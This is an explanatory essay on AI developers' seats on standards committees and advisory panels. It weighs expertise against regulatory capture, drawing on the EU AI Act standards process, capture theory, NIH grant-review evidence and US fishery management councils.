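# AI developers on standards committees and advisory panels: expertise, capture and the evidence from fishery councils

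## Where AI developers help to write the rules, and why fishery councils are a useful comparison

When governments regulate artificial intelligence, legislators usually set broad duties, standards committees turn those duties into procedures that engineers can follow, and outside panels advise ministries and testing agencies. Many of these bodies include employees of AI developers, the companies whose models and systems the rules cover. These employees know things about the technology that few others know, and their employers usually save money when the rules are weak. Other industries have had the same arrangement for much longer. In the United States, people who earn their living from fishing have helped set fishing rules for federal waters since 1976, through eight regional fishery management councils.

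The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 is an example of how AI developers help to write the rules. This international standard covers who is responsible for AI work inside an organisation, which risks to assess and what to document. According to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, a Microsoft employee edited the standard. The same person also edited the corresponding item on JTC 21, the joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC that writes standards for the EU's AI Act. Article 17 of that Act requires any company that provides a "high-risk" AI system (one used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, for instance) to run a quality management system. Microsoft would have to comply for any such system it sells.

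An expert who sat on both committees told the group that large US technology firms pushed hard for Europe to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as its quality management standard. That would have been convenient for Microsoft, which already tells customers that they can use the ISO/IEC 42001 certification of its Copilot assistant in their own compliance assessments. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, mainly because it addresses risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, kept what fitted and wrote its own standard, EN 18286. The campaigners say the argument delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

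A Microsoft employee edited both texts. Nothing in this account shows that the editor did anything improper, and the evidence of pressure comes from an anonymous source. Whether the editor's employer matters depends a good deal on what kind of body the editor served on.

### Three kinds of body, and how much power each has

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021, with the Danish standards body as its secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Experts join a national body, normally for a fee, and that body sends them to the European committee. They draft the standards in working groups, where they speak for themselves and their companies and try to reach consensus. Only national delegations cast formal votes, each following a position agreed at home. A company therefore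 has no vote of its own, though one with offices in several countries can help to shape several national positions. Four bodies representing small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups receive EU money to take part, but they have no vote either.

The international counterpart is SC 42, the AI subcommittee that ISO and IEC run jointly, which works through national bodies in much the same way. Its standards are not binding by themselves, but they gain force when others adopt them. The final draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), which became ISO/IEC 42001, carried a notice from ISO and IEC reminding reviewers that national regulations might one day refer to it. European standards bodies often adopt international standards directly. In December 2023, such adoptions made up 35 per cent of CEN's standards and 81 per cent of CENELEC's.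 CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) also committed that committee to mirroring ISO and IEC work wherever that made sense. A draft that looks like voluntary guidance in SC 42 may therefore become the starting text for something with legal weight a few years later.

AI developers also join consortia and panels around AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and write guidance on them. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. In 2024 NIST formed a consortium of more than 200 organisations around the institute, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Organisations apply to join, rather than being appointed, and sign a research agreement with NIST. Members comment, supply expertise and join working groups,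 while agency staff decide what the guidance will contain. Companies can choose whether to follow the guidance.

Government advisory boards have the least formal power and often the most famous members. When the US Department of Homeland Security created an AI Safety and Security Board in 2024, the Secretary chose its members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Such a board makes recommendations, which the official who receives them can ignore. This is slightly odd, since the people who draft text with legal effect are standards officers and consultants who are little known outside the field.

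The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT, does not fit neatly into any of these groups. The Commission had still not asked for any standards for these models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date. It points companies to the code instead. The Commission appointed outside chairs to lead the drafting, and model developers had workshops with the chairs. A developer can use the code to show how it complies, but only a harmonised standard brings the legal benefit described next.

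### How a harmonised standard gains legal effect

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Firms that follow it are presumed to comply with EU law. Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards bodies. EN 18286, the quality management standard that came out of the dispute above, is the first to complete this process for the AI Act, so its history can serve as the example.

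The Commission starts the process by sending a request to the European standards bodies. It sent the AI request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, before the Act became law, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one of August 2025.

The next stage is drafting. JTC 21 approved the quality management project in October 2024. Seven Commission officials have been registered with the committee as observers. They explain the law, comment on drafts and warn of problems, but they have no vote and do not write the drafts.

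The draft then goes out for public enquiry, which for EN 18286 ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft, writes that national bodies had twelve weeks to vote and comment, while the 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, among them trade unions and equality bodies, could only comment. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had by then promised that, before public enquiry, it would check every standard it had requested. Otherwise it might have discovered only at the end that a text was unusable.

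After the enquiry, the committee revises the draft and the national bodies hold a formal vote. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July. At this point it was a published European standard with no special legal effect.

The Commission then assesses the finished text against the Act and its own request. For AI, its own staff do this, although it has relied on outside consultants for other laws. The assessors use a checklist to check, for example, that the requirements leave no room for arbitrary choices and that the tests are reproducible.

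If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it did for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026. From that day, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duties in Article 17. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Companies don't have to use a harmonised standard, but one that doesn't must work out for itself what the law requires and be ready to prove that it has done enough, so most will probably use the standard. The presumption of conformity matters even more because most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, with no outside body checking the work. In those cases, a committee that includes developers writes the standard, and each developer then judges whether its own system meets it. These duties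 do not apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in an amending act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, and the first will take effect on 2 December 2027.

The extent of the Commission's responsibility for the content of harmonised standards is disputed. In the *James Elliott Construction* case of 2016, the EU's Court of Justice treated these standards as part of EU law and required the Commission to monitor their development in detail. The Commission accepts that duty but maintains that it may only check whether a standard matches the legislation, and may not interfere in the technical substance. In 2024 the Court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards, which the Commission reads as covering standards only once they are cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay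 closed, so the public gains a right to see the text only after negotiations over it have ended. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. In November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, according to the notice *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

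### What counts as capture

People who worry about industry seats are usually worried about capture. The word is sometimes used for any rule that a company likes, which is too loose a definition for weighing evidence.

The modern theory of capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a small industry with a great deal at stake will organise and press its case, while millions of voters who each lose a little will not. One of his examples was American states' weight limits for trucks, which varied with the strength of the interests for and against trucking. The theory explains well why capture should be common, but it is much less help in deciding whether a particular rule is an example of capture, since a rule that benefits an industry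 might also be sensible.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss took up that problem in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They complained that scholars were too quick to infer capture from an outcome that industry happened to like, and they proposed a narrower definition with a heavier burden of proof. In their sense, which is the one adopted here, capture occurs when a regulated industry bends rules, by its own intent and action, toward its interest and away from the public's. A finding of capture then has to show the following:

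1. There is a public interest that somebody can state, and defend, without reference to who won.
2. The rule, or the way officials apply it, shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
3. The industry acted to bring about the shift, and its action plausibly caused a good part of it.

Influence needs only part of the third condition. A developer's engineer who points out that a proposed test gives different results on different days has influenced the rule, and probably improved it. Lobbying is an activity that may fail, or may change a rule in a harmless way. Good advice can also benefit the person who gives it. Suppose a skipper tells a fishery council that a very short season forces boats out in dangerous weather. The skipper would like a longer season, but that doesn't make the point less true, and US fisheries law also directs councils to promote safety at sea.

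The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 roughly meets the first of these conditions, because Article 17 serves an Act meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Commission could explain why the international standard missed that aim. The text of the European standard does not meet the second. The ISO notion of risk would have let companies trade harm to people against commercial opportunity, but the Commission objected and JTC 21 wrote something else. On the third, there is testimony of a push by large firms. Judging by the wording, then, this was a largely unsuccessful attempt to influence a standard.

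The delay is harder to judge. Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and a postponement is worth money to the companies that would have to comply. If firms had prolonged the argument to get it, that could reasonably count as capture, even though the final text came out well. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory suggested that large technology firms might be causing delay on purpose, but because they preferred to keep the work at the international level. Even that is only a suspicion, and a committee writing a new kind of standard to a two-year deadline could easily have been late without deliberate delay.

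Industry can also gain from rules that are too strict. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists to AI. Both groups supported bans on alcohol sales, the Baptists from conviction and the bootleggers because a ban was good for business. On this account, the large AI companies may welcome heavy safety rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. The institute prefers private governance to regulation, which gives it a reason to tell the story this way, but the mechanism is plausible. Anyone who claims that industry has captured a committee should therefore also say whether the rule became too lax or too burdensome, and for whom.

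Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement. Under weak capture, industry has made the rules worse, but they still do more good than harm, so a weakly captured body may be worth repairing.

For AI, the first condition is likely to cause the most trouble. Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?* that the AI Act leaves some very contested questions to standards bodies, such as how a company should assess and reduce bias in its data. If reasonable people cannot agree on how much bias is acceptable, it is hard to show that a committee moved away from the right answer. This is one reason to look for evidence in a field where the public interest is easier to define.

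### What a fishery council is

In the Magnuson-Stevens Act of 1976, Congress divided federal waters, which reach 200 nautical miles from the coast, among eight regional councils. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Regional Fishery Management Councils* (2026) describes who sits on them. The chief marine fisheries official of each state in the region and the regional director of the National Marine Fisheries Service are voting members by virtue of their office. The Secretary of Commerce appoints the other voting members, for terms of up to three years, from lists that state governors submit. Many of these appointees come from commercial or recreational fishing. Members from the Coast Guard, the State Department and other agencies attend without a vote. Each council elects its chair and decides by majority.

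A council's main job is to prepare a management plan for each fishery that needs one. The plan may cover seasons, gear, closed areas and who gets which share of the fish. It must provide for an annual limit on the total catch from a stock, and the council may not set that limit above what its scientific committee recommends. Each plan must meet ten national standards in the statute. The first requires councils to prevent overfishing while achieving the "optimum yield" from each fishery, roughly the sustainable catch that most benefits the country.

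A council proposes a plan, and after a period of public comment the Secretary has 30 days to approve it, approve part of it or reject it. If the council will not fix a rejected plan, the Secretary can write one. But the Secretary needs the agreement of a majority of the council's voting members to impose a system that restricts who may fish, and of three quarters of them to repeal a council's plan.

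Harmonised standards are made in a somewhat similar way. In both cases, a body that includes industry members drafts the text, and a public authority can reject it more easily than rewrite it. The Commission, too, can step in as a last resort, by issuing "common specifications" under Article 41 of the AI Act if the standards prove deficient. The most obvious difference is that government officials have votes on a fishery council, while the Commission's observers on JTC 21 do not.

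After fifty years, it is still unsettled who should have a seat on the fishery councils. The Congressional Research Service's *The Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act (MSA)* (2026) lists bills before the current Congress that would add Rhode Island to the Mid-Atlantic council and reserve voting seats on the North Pacific council for particular fishing sectors.

Fishery councils are a useful comparison mostly because of the records they keep. They record their votes, and members nominated by governors must disclose financial interests in fishing, so researchers can test whether people with a stake in a decision vote differently from people without one. Recusal rules, which bar some members from some votes, provide further evidence. The fisheries service also estimates the state of each stock it can assess. In its report for 2023, it classed 47 stocks, 18 per cent of those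 with a known status, as overfished, meaning too depleted to sustain their highest long-run catch. Congress made major amendments to the rules in 1996 and 2006, the second of which turned the scientists' recommendation into a ceiling, so researchers can compare the same councils before and after. Very little of this exists for AI. The platform where JTC 21 keeps its documents lists each expert's national standards body but not their employer, and the code of conduct asks participants not to reveal one another's affiliations without consent. There is also no agreed measure yet, comparable to a count of fish, of whether an AI standard has achieved its purpose.

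## The case for giving industry a seat

Most people who defend industry seats know that companies will push for rules that suit them, but think the rules would be worse without the companies. Developers know things about their models, tests and costs that outsiders don't, and rules that outsiders write alone tend to be unworkable or soon out of date. Companies also comply more willingly with rules they helped make. A company without a seat will still try to influence the rules in private.

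The European Commission makes much the same argument. Corporate Europe Observatory asked it how it protects JTC 21 from capture, given how many of the committee's members work for companies or consultancies. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the Commission called the industry majority "a functional feature of standards", because standards are highly technical and should draw on industry's knowledge.

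### Mueller and Yoo's argument for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025), two legal scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, make the fullest version of this case for AI in *Taking Standards Seriously*. They compare private standards with regulation as it works in practice, following the economist Harold Demsetz, who warned against rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They don't claim that private standards are ideal, but they rank them above regulation on four dimensions, which they call governance architecture, stakeholder involvement, agility and scale.

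Mueller and Yoo would rather have several voluntary standards compete for users than have a regulator choose a single design, since a regulator's bad choice binds everyone. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi had better range and speed and won. Standards bodies can also use the knowledge of people who build AI systems and, if they admit civil society groups too, can earn public acceptance. Another argument is that a standard crosses borders more easily than a law, so a company can build one system for many countries.

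Supporters of industry seats offer the most evidence on agility, though most of it shows only that legislators struggle to keep up. The first draft of the EU's AI Act assumed that each AI system would serve a particular purpose. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft to cover general-purpose models. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on developers who trained models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A few months later, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 reportedly matched leading Western models with much less computing power. Thresholds like this do become outdated, although both the Act and the bill let officials change them.

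Committees can be slow too. The first AI Act standard gained legal effect more than three years after the Commission asked for it. Mueller and Yoo admit that standards bodies often recreate the procedures that slow agencies down, because those procedures make the result legitimate. They also warn against standardising too early. In the 1980s ISO, which now runs the main international AI committee with IEC, planned an elaborate architecture for computer networks in advance, with the backing of many governments. It lost to the protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers wanted to see working implementations before they approved a design. That is a good argument for including people who build the technology on standards committees.

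A bigger difficulty is that Mueller and Yoo are defending voluntary standards. Companies can ignore a bad voluntary standard, and a rival standard can replace it. A harmonised standard gives a legal advantage to firms that follow it, and no competing text offers that advantage unless the Commission cites it too, so most of the competitive check disappears. Mueller and Yoo are also defending a better kind of committee than the ones now writing AI standards. They complain that independent experts and civil society groups cannot formally take part in ISO/IEC work except through national bodies, and that ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs to read.

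Their points about knowledge, compliance and lobbying don't depend on standards being voluntary, so they are more useful for judging industry seats.

### Knowledge, compliance and lobbying

The first Trump administration and the Biden administration both tried to hire AI experts for the government, but Mueller and Yoo doubt that agencies can keep up with companies that offer new AI PhDs as much as $800,000. They also say a few generalists would not be enough, because testing a self-driving car has little in common with testing a medical diagnostic system. The people who build and run a system usually see its failures first, and they learn which precautions work outside the laboratory. AI safety institutes need the companies' cooperation even to test an unreleased model.

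Fishers have knowledge of a similar kind. *Conflicts Of Interest On Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Cloutier 1996) retells the political economist Elinor Ostrom's example of inshore fishers in Alanya, Turkey. Each season a local cooperative lists the eligible fishers and the usable sites. The fishers draw lots for starting places and then rotate, so everyone gets an equal chance at the good spots. Officials could not have drawn up that list without sending staff to fish there for a long time. The fishers also more or less enforce the system themselves, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will notice if someone else is there. They take the few disputes to the local coffeehouse.

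Cloutier also writes that when fishers have no part in the work, and their livelihoods suffer under official limits based on data they know to be inadequate, they tend towards confrontation, civil disobedience or outright sabotage. Mueller and Yoo likewise expect a company that helped to write a standard to go beyond superficial compliance, but they rely on regulatory theory and offer no data on AI companies. The comparison with Alanya also gives them little support, because a developer cannot watch a rival's internal testing the way a fisher can watch the next boat.

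Mueller and Yoo say the knowledge that makes companies useful also makes capture easier. A company can steer a technical choice toward its own interest, or use it to raise smaller rivals' costs, and members with less expertise may not notice. Large companies employ people who do nothing but standards work, so they can respond to every proposal and submit many of their own. Consensus rules don't necessarily stop them. If civil society groups make up 15 per cent of a committee and most of them object, the committee can still declare consensus once it has made a genuine effort to meet their objections. Mueller and Yoo suggest requiring consensus within each group of stakeholders and giving the weaker groups financial support.

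Mueller and Yoo's main reply is that ordinary regulation has the same flaw. They cite an article by Senator Elizabeth Warren on a study of the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the agency as public interest groups did. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks government rules are free of industry influence. But a company with a seat can still lobby, and Mueller and Yoo accept that companies may have more influence when they help to decide than when they persuade from outside.

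The benefit of bringing companies into the open also depends on how open the body is. A fishery council records its votes, but JTC 21 shares its minutes and participant lists only with its members. The European Commission advises outsiders who want to see them to join through a national standards body. For most of the public, the committee's work is therefore not much more visible than private lobbying.

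### When a biased expert is still worth hearing

Rule-makers will have trouble finding an unbiased expert. *The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical article, argues that removing financial interests would not eliminate bias, because people research questions they expect to be fruitful and so tend to be too optimistic about their own work. In practice, rule-makers have to decide how much bias is worth accepting for a given amount of knowledge.

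The economist Danielle Li measured both expertise and bias in grant decisions at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of working scientists score applications and the agency funds them almost entirely in order of score (*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, 2017). A 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, sets out the reasoning with a simple model. The value of a funded project to the committee is its quality, and spending the money elsewhere yields a fixed value, U. The committee can't judge quality itself, so it asks a reviewer. A reviewer who works in the project's field sees its quality more clearly but also gets a private benefit, B, if it is funded. That reviewer therefore recommends any project with an expected quality above U − B, although the committee wants to fund only those above U.

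Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 10, that U is 6 and that the reviewer can see quality exactly. Without advice, the committee expects a quality of 5, so it funds nothing and gets 6. With an honest and unbiased reviewer, it funds only projects above 6, and its average result rises to 6.8. If the reviewer's bias, B, is 2, the reviewer also recommends projects between 4 and 6, but the committee still averages 6.6, which is better than it does without advice. If B is 4, the recommended projects have an average quality of 6, the same as U, so the advice is worthless. Above that, the committee should ignore the reviewer. If the reviewer knows less, the advice becomes worthless at a lower level of bias.

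To find out which case applies at the NIH, Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that scored them. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Li measured each application's quality by the citations to closely related articles that the applicant published soon after the review, before the grant could have affected them. This also worked for rejected applications, because applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research they propose.

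Reviewers may cite someone because that person does good work. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers. Some of those reviewers were permanent members, who serve four-year terms and have more influence, and others were temporary. Two applicants who were each cited by two reviewers should be of about the same quality on average, but the one cited by two permanent members has more influential connections.

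Each additional close reviewer among the permanent members raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. These reviewers favoured applications in their own field regardless of quality, but they were also better at telling strong applications from weak ones. If the committees had treated the applicants like strangers, they would have lost the knowledge along with the bias, and the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2 to 3 per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published article, gives the fall as about 3 per cent and quotes Li's conclusion that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

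This is good evidence that excluding interested experts can make decisions worse, but weaker evidence for seats on AI committees, because the margin is small and the interests are different. NIH reviewers score other scientists' applications, and their bias is mostly a preference for their own kind of science. A developer's employee helps write rules for the employer's products, which probably means a larger B. An NIH committee also has 25 to 50 members, so one reviewer has a limited effect on the average score, while a few people who do most of the drafting can greatly influence a standard.

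Bias may also discourage people from taking part. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li asking whether a researcher who expects reviewers to be hostile to her field would still put effort into a good application. A small company or a consumer group might similarly decide that joining a committee full of large firms isn't worth the fee and the time.

Adding experts may help. In a theoretical model, Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb (*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, 2021) show that a decision-maker can gain from a second expert who is as biased as the first, or even more biased. Mueller and Yoo are likewise reassured by differences within the industry, since chipmakers, cloud companies, model developers and firms that build applications on other companies' models don't all want the same rules. The model supports them only partly, because in it the decision-maker does better with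 two experts who have equal biases than with two whose biases point in opposite directions.

### Fishers lose if the fish run out

Congress also gave fishers seats because they had a stake in the fishery. According to NOAA Fisheries' *Final Rule* (2020), a notice from the federal fisheries service, the council system was meant for "knowledgeable people with a stake in fishery management". People who live by fishing have a reason to look after the fish, because they lose their income if the fish disappear. Cloutier quotes Senator Warren Magnuson, for whom the 1976 act is named, calling the councils the best hope of decisions that would both protect the fish and have the fishers' support. The immediate threat at the time was foreign fleets, which in 1975 took 6.4 billion of the 7 billion pounds of fish caught between 12 and 200 miles from the US coast.

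A fisher's interest in the stock doesn't automatically lead to restraint. Ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 article "The Tragedy of the Commons" explains why. If 100 boats share a stock, and one extra haul earns a boat $1,000 now but costs the whole fishery $5,000 in later catches, the boat bears only $50 of that cost, so it takes the haul. If all 100 boats do this, each earns $1,000 and loses $5,000. No skipper gains by holding back alone, but each would be $4,000 better off under a rule that stopped everyone. A fishery council can propose such a rule, so fishers who wouldn't limit their own catch alone might still vote for a limit that applies to everyone.

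This works only while members are voting on the health of the whole stock. Senator Ted Stevens told colleagues during the debates on the act that the councils would have authority over conservation but not over economic matters. By 1992 American companies had completely replaced foreign fleets in US waters, and in five years they had put more than $1 billion into new boats and floating factories in the Bering Sea and the Gulf of Alaska. Councils increasingly had to divide the catch between rival American groups. A member may then gain more by winning a bigger share than by protecting the stock, particularly if they have to pay off a boat in the next few years.

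The stewardship argument has a more basic problem with AI, because much of the harm falls on people outside the industry. Someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring system is neither the system's developer nor its customer. Suppose the 100 boats are 100 developers, that each can earn $1,000 by skipping a safety test, and that each skipped test does $5,000 of damage, of which only $500 falls on the developers as a group. If they all skip the test, each one earns $1,000 and loses $500, so even if they cooperated perfectly, they would vote to let everyone skip it. Ostrom found that successful schemes for sharing a resource usually let most of the people affected by the rules help to change them. A committee of fishers comes much closer to that than a committee of developers.

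Mueller and Yoo think other pressures can give developers a stake. US discrimination, negligence and product liability laws already apply to AI systems. Companies that chose a weak standard over a stricter one with public-interest support would risk a backlash and might provoke heavier government regulation. In the example, each of these pressures would move some of the remaining $4,500 of damage back onto the industry.

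It is hard to say how much they would move. Liability works best when a victim can identify the system and prove that it caused the harm, and Mueller and Yoo accept that existing law fits AI imperfectly and adapts slowly. They also admit that a standard against bias might not help a company's profits, at least in the short term. The threat of regulation works only if the government is willing to regulate. Mueller and Yoo prefer private standards partly because the second Trump administration is hostile to federal agencies, but that hostility also makes the threat less believable. In Europe, legislators have already postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

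Part of the stewardship argument still applies to AI developers. They lose money when their products fail in front of customers, and they benefit directly from technical standards that let different systems work together. They may also want a common rule for the same reason skippers do. A company that would like to test a model for longer may hesitate if its rivals won't, and one company's scandal can bring regulation for all of them. On these subjects, a developer's interest in good rules is fairly similar to a fisher's interest in the stock. When a system harms people who never chose to use it, developers still have the knowledge to help but much less self-interest in doing so.

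## The case that industry seats lead to capture

Critics of industry seats doubt that a stake in the fishery makes fishers careful, and they usually begin with the councils' membership. In *Membership of the eight Regional Fishery Management Councils in the United States*, Okey (2003) found that commercial fishing interests held 49 per cent of the appointed voting seats between 1990 and 2001, recreational fishing interests held 33 per cent, and everyone else held 17 per cent. The shares stayed much the same throughout. Okey calls the process "industry-captured" and argues that it gives members an incentive to make decisions that undermine national sustainability goals, even goals they have all agreed to.

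The law partly explains the pattern. Before making nominations, a governor must consult commercial and recreational fishing representatives where practicable, and the Secretary of Commerce must try to balance the two groups. Eagle, Newkirk and Thompson (2003), in *Taking Stock of the Regional Fishery Management Councils*, point out that the law had no comparable requirement to seat conservation groups or the general public. But some recreational members had no business to protect. Of the nine appointed members of the Pacific council in June 2003, two were ordinary anglers and two owned sport-fishing businesses.

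The Pew Charitable Trusts, whose work includes conservation, initiated and sponsored the study by Eagle and colleagues. The researchers used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain six years of members' financial disclosure forms and the federal fisheries service's records of recusals. They also surveyed members of the New England, Gulf of Mexico, Pacific and North Pacific councils. More than half of the voting members responded, but only 24 per cent of those on the Gulf council did. The researchers later heard that someone had advised Gulf members against taking part in such surveys.

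More than 60 per cent of appointed members had a direct financial interest in fisheries that their own council managed, not counting people who worked for fishing associations but did not fish. In 2002, 83 per cent of appointed members represented fishing, and on four of the eight councils these members had a majority of all the votes, even counting the government officials. The service could find paperwork for only two recusals since 1997, a period in which members took part in thousands of decisions. Over 90 per cent of the appointed members who answered said they represented a particular sector of the industry. About a third of all respondents remembered at least one vote in which a colleague's financial interest had made it unfair for that colleague to take part.

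Eagle and colleagues say there is no point in worrying that industry will capture the councils, because "their members are the industry". This report uses a stricter definition of capture, which requires a rule to have moved away from the public interest.

They also answer the argument that fishers will protect the stock they depend on. Drawing on research into people who share a resource, they give four reasons why fishers tend to put the short term first. Fishers hope that gloomy forecasts will turn out wrong, and they give little weight to benefits that are years away. Like most people, they will risk a large future loss to avoid a small one now. They are also slow to blame themselves for the decline of the stock. A rule that binds everyone removes the fear that rivals will take the fish, but it does not remove these tendencies.

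### The king mackerel quota

The most detailed example in *Taking Stock* is the 1992–93 quota for king mackerel in the Gulf of Mexico. Eagle and colleagues use it to show what happens when the same council decides both the total catch and who gets it. A larger total is easier to divide, so the council has a reason to raise it.

The stock was already overfished. Federal scientists favoured a quota of about 5 million pounds, with 6.1 million as the upper limit. The council's mackerel committee recommended the full 6.1 million. A long-standing policy would give recreational anglers 68 per cent of that, or about 4.2 million pounds. The council expected 280,000 fishing trips and counted each fish as ten pounds, so the anglers' share came to one and a half fish per person per trip. The limit had to be a whole number, which meant cutting it from three to one, and many members did not want to go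 below two.

The council therefore raised the total to 7.8 million pounds, almost a million more than even the industry's advisory panel had recommended, and the commercial share rose with it. When boats on Florida's Gulf coast caught most of the commercial quota for the area, the council recommended reopening the fishery so that boats on the Atlantic coast could catch another 259,000 pounds. The total catch that season was 9.8 million pounds. Scientists estimated a more than 80 per cent chance that this exceeded the safe level. The federal representative on the council had voted against the quota as unlawful, but the service's regional administrator later approved it.

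This is good evidence that a council moved away from the public interest, because the quota can be compared with a scientific figure, but it is weaker evidence that industry seats were the reason. The extra fish went first to anglers, who are numerous and vote in state elections. One former council member described state fisheries directors as "the most susceptible to constituent pressures", so a council of officials alone might have done the same.

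### What experts and news reports say about AI

Regulators may find it harder to resist industry influence in AI than in fishing. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows much more than its regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. AI meets all three. Direct evidence of influence on AI rules is harder to get, so researchers have relied on interviews and press coverage.

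Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews, one of them with a group, and found the participants through lists of experts, web searches and personal referrals. Seven of the interviews were with people in government or research, and the other ten were with people in civil society, mainly at think tanks in the United States and Europe. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. These were the most common answers:

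| Way of influencing policy | Interviews (of 17) | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, hearings and social events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding or promoting researchers who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or sharing it selectively |
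| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefiting when policymakers defer to people they regard as more expert or important |
| Media capture | 7 | Influencing journalists and news coverage |

Most of the experts feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the possibility of companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that this applied to AI at the time.

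*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts caused by people's positions, market power, evasion of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. The team then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 of the articles on AI regulation that seven experts had collected over more than ten months of weekly meetings. The other 75 came from a Google News search covering three periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. From the 24,629 results, the team kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the title, checked the remaining titles by hand and took a sample spread across the three periods.

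Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some but not all of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final set of 249 instances. All but 11 of the articles contained at least one instance. The most common types were influence over public debate and evasion of existing law on matters such as privacy and copyright.

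### How a member can shape a rule without winning a vote

Companies can use most of these mechanisms, such as lobbying, funding research and courting journalists, without a seat on a committee. A seat gives them other opportunities, and a member can use most of those without winning a vote.

Capture can begin before there is any text, when the committee decides what to work on and what to measure. An employee of a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that this early stage was potentially the most important, because it settles what the eventual law looks like. An AI ethics researcher complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main measure of ethical AI. A committee that accepted that measure could write a strict standard and still miss the effects of AI on jobs or inequality. In 2003, fishery councils had a similar power to define "overfished"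 for each stock, so the federal service had to judge them against targets they had set themselves. For many stocks, they had not written a definition.

Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage over everyone who comments on it. Suppose a draft standard has 60 clauses, and its opponents have time to fight ten of them and win six. The other 54 stay as the first author wrote them. Councils may have a similar advantage when they send plans to the federal fisheries service. According to Eagle and colleagues, the service rejected part of only 62 of about 860 plans, amendments and annual specifications between 1980 and 2000. Usually it rejected a single measure out of about twenty, or roughly one measure in 250 overall. This figure may exaggerate the drafters' power, because the service has a voting representative on each council who can warn members that a measure is likely to fail, though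 in the king mackerel case the council ignored the warning and still got its quota.

AI companies can also provide a first draft of the rules without being asked. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. Some of the experts worried that company policies like this one would set the agenda for regulation. These policies might also be good, in which case regulators would be sensible to copy them.

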